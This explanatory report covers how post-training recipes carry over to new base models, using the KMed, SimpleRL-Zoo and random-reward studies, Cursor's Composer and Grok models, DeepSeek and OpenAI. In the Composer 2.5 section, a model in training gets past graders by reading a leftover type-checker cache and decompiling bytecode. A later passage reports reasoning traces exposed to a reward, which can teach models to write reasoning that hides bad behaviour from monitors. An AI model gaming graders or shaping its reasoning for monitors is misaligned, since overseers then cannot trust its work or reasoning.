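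## Applying the same training procedure to a different base

A developer can put a new model into an old scaffold in minutes, but reusing a training recipe on a new base means paying for the training again. Reuse saves only the work of finding out which stages, rewards and settings to use, and it saves less if the old choices don't suit the new base.

### What a developer can copy and what needs tuning

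| Part of the recipe | On a new base | Why the old choice may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Order of stages, algorithm, training code | Runs unchanged | The new base may not need a stage, or may need one more |
| Reward rule | Usually runs unchanged | A strict rule on format can punish a base that can't follow it yet |
| Learning rate, strength of penalties | A starting point | The best value depends on the model's size and weights |
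| Data proportions | A starting point | The new base may already have some of the skills |
| Task difficulty | Needs new pass rates | Tasks may have become too easy or may still be too hard |
| Length limit | Needs a check | Models differ in how long they write and how much text they can handle |

Developers find the best settings for a new base largely by trial, as Olmo 3's developers did with learning rates. The settings also affect one another, so developers need to test them in combination. Testing every combination of three values for each of four settings takes 81 trial runs. If each uses 2% of the final run's compute, the search uses 1.6 times as much compute as the final run. In practice, developers test a few combinations and accept that they may miss the best one.

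### One medical recipe on two models

The KMed team at the Korean company NAVER provides a recent test of a whole recipe. In November 2026 it described KMed-31B, a medical model made from Google's Gemma-4-31B, and then applied the same recipe to Qwen3.8-27B. The team defined the recipe by types of task and feedback, without reference to a particular base:

1. Sort medical tasks into four categories: open-ended exam questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis from a case description, and consultations with patients or clinicians.
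2. Train a specialist for each category. Three of them learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching a reference answer. The consultation specialist learns from 50,000 demonstrations and then from two rounds of reinforcement learning graded with rubrics.
3. Combine the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, using the difference between each specialist's probabilities and those of a pretrained reference model.

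Both starting models had already been through general post-training, so the experiment shows how well specialised training transfers between finished models. This is easier than post-training a raw base model.

The main tests were HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, two sets of health conversations that a judge grades against physician-written criteria. The table gives the scores of the versions that reason before answering.

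| Test | Gemma before | Gemma after | Gain | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.8 | 51.5 | 27.7 | 35.6 | 50.1 | 14.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 42.0 | 59.2 | 17.2 | 46.9 | 56.3 | 9.4 |

Qwen gained about half as much as Gemma, but it started higher and finished within three points of it on both tests. The demonstrations and rubrics may set a level that either model can reach, although two models are too few to establish this. Retention can't be calculated for Qwen because nobody trained a version of it with a recipe designed for it.

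The side effects also differed between Gemma and Qwen. On four sets of multiple-choice medical questions, scores barely changed for the reasoning version of Gemma but rose by roughly one to four points for Qwen. Without reasoning, Gemma improved from 23.0 to 41.9 on HealthBench Hard and from 37.9 to 50.2 on HealthBench Professional, but lost 2.7 points on instruction-following and 2.6 on calling software functions. Qwen improved on all six general tests.

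Some of the HealthBench gain comes from longer answers, which tend to meet more criteria. Correcting for length shrinks the non-reasoning Gemma model's gain from 18.9 points to 6.8 on HealthBench Hard and from 12.3 to 8.9 on HealthBench Professional.

The team changed some things for Qwen. The distillation step needs a pretrained reference model, and Qwen3.8-27B has no public one, so the team substituted a base from the earlier Qwen3.5 generation with a different design. The team also trained specialists in all four categories, while the reasoning version of Gemma had only three. The published list of training settings covers the non-reasoning Gemma run, so it doesn't show how much retuning Qwen needed.

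The recipe's training questions and judge were also more closely tied to Gemma than its steps were. The team had removed multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in all or none of ten attempts, and used Gemma to judge the consultation answers during training.

Reusing the training procedure saved design work but little computation. Based on the published settings, the non-reasoning Gemma run took about 490,000 graded attempts, and distillation took another 51,000.

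### One recipe on ten bases

Broader comparisons date from early 2025, when most open projects on reinforcement learning for reasoning used Qwen2.5 models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one recipe to ten base models without supervised fine-tuning first. Each model trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, generated eight attempts at a time, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

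| Base | Training problems | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
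| Qwen2.5 14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

Every base improved, but the training procedure varied slightly between them. Zeng and colleagues matched the problems to the base (see table), gave four of the weaker models a simpler prompt, and made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times stronger for the two largest models.

These adjustments mattered. When Mistral 7B trained on the hard problems, its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, did worse when trained on easier problems. Deducting a point for answers in the wrong format made Llama 3.1 8B collapse, because it spent its training learning the format. Many of Qwen2.5-Math 7B's answers were cut short because it can handle only about 4,000 tokens of context, well below the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

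The order of stages also needed checking, because the usual first stage, supervised fine-tuning, hurt Mistral Small 24B. The model reached 49.6 without it, 44.6 after 20 steps on a general set of example answers, and 34.0 after 4,000 steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that examples with longer reasoning might avoid this loss.

### Habits that a base already has

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why one base improves and another stalls. They trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B identically on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models performed poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

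Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen these behaviors only if they appear in successful attempts.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. Llama then matched Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. It did equally well when every example had a wrong answer, as long as the examples showed the habits. Examples padded with meaningless tokens to the same length left it at roughly 30–35%, so length alone didn't help.

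A small set of imperfect examples can make an existing training procedure work on a base model that lacks a needed habit, which is encouraging for reuse. But Countdown is a narrow game, and the examples came from the same game.

### Random rewards

Much of a recipe's apparent success can come from the base model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain depended on rewarding correct answers. The same random rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

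Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing code, although nothing runs the code. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. They suspected that the increase came from the clipping rule in GRPO, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, for instance to 1.2 times its old value. Under that limit, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise by 0.10, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random updates could therefore favour whatever the model already does most.

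Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They argue that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a third explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math 7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

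However, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the average gains after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Very low | 0.4 | 0.5 |
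| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

The last figure is an average of eight runs that varied widely. Four reached 59% or more, and the others gained much less. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues then trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint still gained more. It gained 13.7 points with one set of attempts and 4.5 with a second set, while the other checkpoint gained 2.9 and 0.6. Chen's account can't explain this, since both checkpoints learned from the same lucky mistakes. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best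 run of a later mid-training checkpoint. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

Random rewards can also ruin a model's abilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that this happened in a controlled setting when the training prompts covered a broad range of tasks.

The cause remains unsettled, but as an inexpensive precaution, a developer who has tested a recipe on one base can repeat the run with random rewards. If most of the gain remains, the recipe mainly brought out an ability the base already had, and the next base may respond differently.

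### Preparing a base in mid-training

A developer can also change the base model to suit the training procedure. *OctoThinker* starts from the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B wrote steadily longer solutions and improved, while Llama 3.2 3B tended to state an answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

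The team gave Llama extra mid-training, usually 20 billion tokens per trial, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. One collection of mathematical web pages helped a lot, while another hardly helped at all. Using question-and-answer text with long reasoning for a tenth of the mix helped further but made the later training unstable. Adding instruction-following examples as 1% of the mix improved results with short reasoning.

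The final version used 200 billion tokens of mid-training followed by 20 billion more with worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, these Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The team still had to adjust the recipe by changing the prompt and gradually raising the length limit.

Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected for the four habits. Llama then improved as Qwen had, without any examples written to prime it.

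Preparing someone else's base model this way takes a lot of compute compared with training on 8,000 problems. A laboratory that makes its own base models runs mid-training anyway, so the extra work is mostly choosing the text. If it knows which recipe will follow, it can choose text that contains the behaviour the recipe is supposed to reinforce.

### Predicting whether a recipe will work

A base model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much it will gain from post-training. The *OctoThinker* team found that improvements from mid-training often appeared only after reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues started from two checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

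A better measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's pass rate on a problem is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one base always solves 3.5% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 3.5% chance of solving each problem. Both average 3.5% on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts per problem, the first still solves 3.5% of them and the second solves about 68% at least once. On most problems, reinforcement learning can reinforce the second base's occasional successes, but the first base produces none.

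In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on robots, cites evidence that pass@k with many attempts predicts the final result better than the score after supervised fine-tuning does. Measuring pass@k requires no training, so a developer can do it on the day a new base is ready.

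Training can still succeed on a base model with a low pass@k. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that a model can learn behaviour almost absent from its base if the reward is accurate and gives frequent feedback during the task. However, many real tasks give feedback only at the end.

Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, may also help predict how well a model performs after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes chess models that learned from human games, then from reasoning traces, then by reinforcement learning. A lower pretraining loss predicted better play after reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved more per unit of reinforcement learning. A one-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern as its pretraining on mathematics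 grew from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

But *Beyond Validation Loss* cites earlier work in which language models with similar losses differed substantially after fine-tuning, and in which very long pretraining made later fine-tuning worse. Loss is probably most useful for comparing checkpoints from a single run, where little else changes. It can't be compared directly between a base model and a successor with new data and a new tokenizer, because loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text.

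The base also affects which problems post-training fixes. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent reinforcement learning runs from one base tend to fix the same problems, and that the pattern is specific to that base. The problems a recipe fixed on one base are therefore a weak predictor of what it will fix on the next.

### Comparing recipes on small runs

Once a base looks suitable, the developer still has to choose among recipes without running each at full size. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on this problem. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each run, which one can write as

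score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The example below uses invented numbers, with R₀ at 20 and B at 1.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Recipe with A = 60, M = 1,000 | Recipe with A = 75, M = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 34 |
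| 10,000 | 56 | 62 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 73 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 hours and compared scores would choose the worse recipe. Fitting the curves can show earlier which recipe has the higher ceiling, if the runs are long enough for the curves to bend.

The team found that recipes differ in their ceilings, but details such as loss averaging and the order of tasks mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. The team's preferred recipe, ScaleRL, followed the forecast closely in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a shorter test, fitting curves to the first 200 training steps and checking them up to step 350.

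*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the idea to tuning. The team searched for the best settings at small and medium compute budgets, fitted a formula for how those settings change with compute, and tested its predictions at ten times the budget. They then used the formula to choose the settings for a run at a hundred times the budget, where a search would have taken too much compute.

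These methods reduce the compute needed for tuning on a given base. A new base still needs tuning, because it can change the starting score, the ceiling and the speed of improvement. The developer can reuse the method and the shape of the curve, but should expect to repeat the small runs.

### Three meanings of "the recipe transfers"

When people say a training recipe transfers, they may mean only that the same steps run on the new base and improve it. By that standard, recipes transfer well, at least when someone adjusts the difficulty and the prompt.

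A claim that a training procedure carries over to a different base may also mean that the gain is as large as before, which is less common. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) tests a reward that encourages longer exploration on three Qwen3 bases. Its advantage over ordinary training was 7.6% with 1.7 billion parameters, 4.4% with 4 billion and 2.5% with 8 billion. The gain may have shrunk because the stronger bases had less left to learn, but the gain on an old base is still a poor forecast of the gain on a new one.

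A developer deciding whether to search again most needs to know whether the recipe that beat its rivals on the old base will also beat them on the new one. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of trimming reasoning traces on three Qwen models. Cutting the middle and keeping the beginning and end had the best average on all three. Using the full trace came second on two models and third on the other.

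Larger comparisons give less reason to expect the ranking of training methods to hold on a new base model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports about 240 runs with eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, and the ranking changed with model size, task and even how answers were scored. The KMed team also saw a reversal on HealthBench Hard. Training a single Gemma model on all four categories at once recovered 89% of the best specialist's gain, while distillation recovered 82%. With Qwen the figures were 77% and 92%, although the Qwen models also reasoned before answering and the Gemma models did not.

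Choosing by a wrong ranking doesn't always lower scores much. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, switching between variants of the loss function changed scores by about one point, while switching between broader kinds of training changed them by about ten. A developer with a new base and only a few trial runs should use them to compare the broader kinds of training, and keep the loss function used on the previous base.

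## What developers keep and what they redo when they change base models

A company's release history shows what the company thought was worth keeping. It can't be used to measure how much of the earlier improvement carried over, because the base, data, tasks and training code all change together.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In 2026 it moved its models first to an open base from Moonshot AI and then to one trained with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

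| Model | Base | Carried over | New or redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (March) | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | Self-summarisation, some numerical settings | Further pretraining, reinforcement learning, parts of the training code |
| Composer 2.5 (May) | The same K2.5 checkpoint | The overall recipe | 25 times as many synthetic tasks, a new feedback method, a different optimizer |
| Grok 4.5 (July) | A larger model trained with SpaceXAI | Records of developers and agents at work | Harder environments, broader data |
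| Grok 4.6 (August) | Apparently Grok 4.5's base, trained further | Grok 4.5, as the writer of example answers | Longer further training, all the example answers |

Cursor didn't disclose the base model of the first Composer, which it released in October 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that a Cursor researcher who was asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model replied only that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning. Moonshot confirmed in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that Composer 2 was built on its Kimi K2.5 model.

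According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor chose K2.5 partly because it runs efficiently. The company also tested how well candidate models predicted the text of Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they kept track of changing information.

Cursor also tried its further pretraining on a much smaller Qwen coding model, using three amounts of compute. Each version then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code also received higher rewards, so the procedure seems to work on at least two unrelated base models.

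The scores below come from Cursor's own scaffold. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot released it | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, K2.5 started 8.2 points behind the model it was about to replace, even though Moonshot had already post-trained it. The two models were about level on the two public tests. If Cursor had swapped one for the other without further training, its users would probably have noticed a worse agent.

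K2.5 trailed Composer 2 partly because it was unfamiliar with Cursor's scaffold. Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own setup, compared with 65.1 in Cursor's. Composer 2's 73.7 is barely above Moonshot's figure, so on that test Cursor's training may mostly have taught the model to work in Cursor's scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beats Moonshot's figure of 50.8 by almost 11 points, which is harder to explain by familiarity with the scaffold.

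The clearest thing Cursor kept from Composer 1.5 is a training method called self-summarisation. When a long task is about to overflow the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The reward for the finished task also applies to the summaries, so training favours summaries that preserve what the model needs later. Cursor reused the code for this method on the new base model, K2.5, but still had to train K2.5 to summarise its own work.

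Some know-how also carried over. Cursor kept a fast approximation in its low-precision arithmetic because it had caused no instability since Composer 1, but a similar approximation in a newer number format made training diverge after about a hundred steps. Cursor also had to change how it divided work among GPUs, because the earlier arrangement limited the size of the mixture-of-experts models it could train.

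Other parts of the recipe addressed one model's habits. During the run, Composer 2 began leaving long reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor monitored for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. A developer can reuse these rewards on the next model, but that model may have different bad habits.

### A second model from the same checkpoint

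Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built on the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, two months later. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company followed the Composer 2 recipe, but Cursor seems to have repeated the further pretraining. It used Muon for that stage, whereas it had used AdamW for Composer 2. Both are optimizers, the rules that turn training errors into weight changes. If Cursor did start again from K2.5, it reused the recipe and tools from Composer 2 but none of the trained weights.

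The task set needed the most new work. During reinforcement learning, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected harder ones and created others as training continued. For one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase without breaking the rest. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the project's existing tests check the result. Because these tasks are made from ordinary code with tests, Cursor can use the same procedure for any later model.

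The graders also needed attention. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents and attributes them partly to the model's growing skill, so a task that was safe for an older model may not be safe for its successor.

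Cursor's new feedback method may be easier to reuse with a new base model. In a task with hundreds of tool calls, a single call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens, and Cursor trains the model to give those changed probabilities without the hint. The teacher is the current model with the hint in its context, so the method doesn't need an older model as the teacher or a matching tokenizer.

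### From Composer to Grok

When Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor was already training a much larger model with SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the companies were training it from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they released their joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* describes it as xAI's 1.5-trillion-parameter V9 foundation model with Cursor's data added. It is therefore unclear how much of the pretraining came before Cursor's contribution.

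Because the new model was a different size, the developers carried over data. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. Those records show how earlier agents behaved, so the new model may have been trained on some of their habits, good and bad. Cursor also used the previous model to help make the new one.

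Many of the reinforcement learning problems had to be new because Cursor wanted ones that even leading models fail. Its engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If agents can now do this work at that scale, reusing an old environment saves less work than it originally took to build, because a replacement would now take less.

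Reused data can also distort benchmark scores. An earlier snapshot of Cursor's code got into Grok 4.5's training data by accident and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't say how large the advantage was, so it left the benchmark out of the announcement and removed the data for future models.

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" with more model-written data on reasoning, more engineering data and an improved optimizer, and then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The wording suggests that the team continued training an existing pretrained model.

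The team had Grok 4.5 write new example answers, across several scaffolds and levels of reasoning effort, instead of reusing the old ones. It then used other model-based checks to remove faulty answers. By then, Grok 4.5 was a better source of answers than the stored dataset. The new answers were still off-policy for Grok 4.6, but in experiments, off-policy text has done the least damage when it came from a closely related model, as it did here.

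Grok 4.6 scored 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 15.7% for Grok 4.5, and 65.9% on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, up from 54%. Its CursorBench score rose only from 66.7% to 69.9%, which may understate the improvement if the leaked code was still raising Grok 4.5's score. SpaceXAI doesn't report how much of the gain came from the longer training, the rewritten answers or the reinforcement learning.

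The larger base hasn't replaced the smaller one. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, but Cursor still offers Composer for everyday work where speed and price matter more, and it plans further models of that size. Cursor could therefore reuse tasks and data made for the large model to train the small one, which may learn from problems that are already too easy for Grok.

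### Two lines with published weights

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data as well as its models, so outsiders can see more of what it kept. The institute first used the Tülu 3 recipe to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 and soon applied it to its own OLMo 2 base. It kept the order of stages, most of the supervised examples, and the tasks with checkable answers, but made new preference pairs, partly from OLMo 2's answers.

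The institute had to replace more for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. Tülu's example answers didn't contain long reasoning traces, so the institute kept many of the prompts and used traces from newer reasoning models. It also switched to preference pairs built on a quality gap between the two answers. It therefore reused many prompts through two changes of base model, but most of the answers through only one.

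DeepSeek used one pretrained model for about a year. It released V3 in December 2024 and trained R1 from the same base a month later. It reused part of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1 on writing and factual questions, and collected new reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1.

DeepSeek then trained the V3 base weights on about 840 billion more tokens for V3.1, mainly so the model could handle longer texts. For V3.2, it replaced the attention mechanism with one that uses only selected earlier tokens, and trained the weights on roughly 940 billion more tokens to adapt them. The company then trained a new set of specialists from the updated base and used their output to train the final model. Kourabi and Patel add that V3.2's training included 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

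DeepSeek repeated much of its post-training even though it never restarted pretraining. It did this partly for compatibility, but also because its methods were improving quickly and a year-old post-trained model was no longer worth preserving. This line of models ended in 2026 with V4, which has a new base.

### OpenAI's long use of one base

OpenAI publishes much less about how its models are related. The claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share the GPT-4o base comes from outside reporting by Kourabi and Patel, not from OpenAI. They attribute 18 months of progress on that base to post-training and more reinforcement learning compute.

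If they are right, OpenAI avoided most of the problem of carrying improvements over to a new base model during the period when reinforcement learning improved fastest. The long sequence shows that a developer can make large gains without a new base, although it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI would have progressed with one.

Kourabi and Patel don't present this as a deliberate choice to protect post-training. They write that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems by January 2026, and they expected faster progress as a result. They also report that OpenAI feeds data from its separate projects back into mid-training, so some old skills may carry over to a new base model.

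### Why a developer might put off a new base

A finished model depends on careful tuning at every stage. When a developer replaces the base, behaviour that worked before may get worse, and staff have to find and repair each regression. K2.5's 8-point deficit on CursorBench is a measured example, though it compares models from two companies. The repairs may cost more in staff time than in compute, so a new base costs more than its pretraining run.

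Selection makes the old base harder to beat. A developer usually arrives at a successful base after many experiments, and keeps the one that turned out well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equally good plans produce bases whose final scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five will on average score about 2.3 points above the mean. If better methods add 0.2 points a month, a single new attempt has this expected lead over the old base:

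lead = 0.2 × months since the old base − 2.3

After nine months the lead is −0.5, so the new base would probably be slightly worse. After 18 months the lead is +1.3. Leading developers can't afford five full-sized pretraining runs, but they choose among smaller trials and saved checkpoints, so a weaker version of the effect is plausible. This effect would explain why a developer can easily beat a base from two years ago but still struggle to beat last year's.

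Hardware provides a rival explanation. A much larger base model needs enough chips for training and servers that can run it at a reasonable price. Older Nvidia servers connected eight chips, while newer ones connect a whole rack and give a model far more fast memory. A developer might wait for those machines before releasing a larger model, and meanwhile improve an existing base with better post-training. It can also update the old base's knowledge with more mid-training, which takes much less compute than a new pretraining run.

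Cursor's history fits the hardware explanation better. The company used another developer's base until it gained access to SpaceXAI's computers, and then trained a far larger model within months. Cursor bases its expectations for that model on both the Colossus 2 computing cluster and the two companies' combined data and methods. But a much larger base can be better overall despite regressions. For a replacement of the same size, tuning may well be the bigger obstacle.

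The two explanations make different predictions. If hardware limits how often developers change bases, new bases should arrive soon after new computing clusters, and developers with spare compute should change bases more often. If regressions are the limit, a developer with plenty of compute would still wait, and a replacement of the same size would take a long time to get from pretraining to release. These predictions are difficult to test from public information because developers seldom publish the dates of their pretraining runs. Some also call a mid-training update a new base, although the underlying pretraining is the same.

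### How much compute goes into post-training

A developer that changes base models most clearly needs new compute to repeat post-training. No single current figure exists for how much, and the estimates below, which compare post-training with pretraining, vary widely in quality.

| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 0.2% | Developer's GPU hours |
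| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | About 5% | Developer's GPU hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch (2025) | Probably under 5% | Outside estimate |
| Qwen models (around January 2026) | About 5% | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% | Developer's statement |

The two outside estimates come from Kourabi and Patel, who add that Google increased the amount for Gemini 3 but still spent little compared with other labs. The DeepSeek figures are the most informative because all three models come from the same pretraining run. The share on that base rose from almost nothing to more than a tenth within a year.

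For Composer 2.5 the proportions may be reversed. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart in which Cursor's further training and reinforcement learning account for 85% of the model's total compute, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 account for 7.5% each. That would make Cursor's share 5.7 times Moonshot's. The text of Cursor's announcement doesn't give this split, and the 85% includes further pretraining, so it isn't directly comparable with the table.

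The larger post-training's share of total compute, the more carryover can save. When post-training takes 5% as much compute as pretraining, a method that halves it lowers the combined total by only 2.4%. If Cursor's part is 85% of the total, halving that part would save 42.5%. A company that builds on somebody else's open weights saves a larger share of its own budget because it doesn't pay for the original pretraining.

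These figures leave out staff time and the price of environments. They may also omit failed runs, which are probably more common on a new base model than on one the team has used for a year.

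## Faults and safety properties that pass, or fail to pass, to the next model

A developer that reuses data, rewards and training code also reuses their faults. Changing the base model stops some faults from reaching the next model but not others, depending on how they are passed on. The same is true of properties the developer wants to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### OpenAI's goblins

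OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one fault through several releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

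The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creatures. That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

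1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those contain a creature.
2. The model mentions creatures more often in later attempts.
3. Some of those attempts become supervised fine-tuning data.
4. Training on that data makes the habit stronger.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of these words. Although GPT-5.5 never shipped with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

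OpenAI doesn't say which base model each release used. The releases before GPT-5.5 may all have shared one, as Kourabi and Patel reported of the GPT-5 series. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that, before GPT-5.5, the company had not completely retrained a base since GPT-4.5, which implies that the habit survived a new pretraining run. If so, copied weights can't explain it, and the fine-tuning data most likely passed it on. But the Nerdy reward may still have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, and OpenAI reports no run without the creature examples, so we don't know how much each contributed.

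A fault in the training setup can also affect several models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward function and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If a reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the traces less useful for detecting bad behaviour. Changing the base model does not fix this, because the same faulty setup trains the new one.

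### Traits hidden in unrelated text

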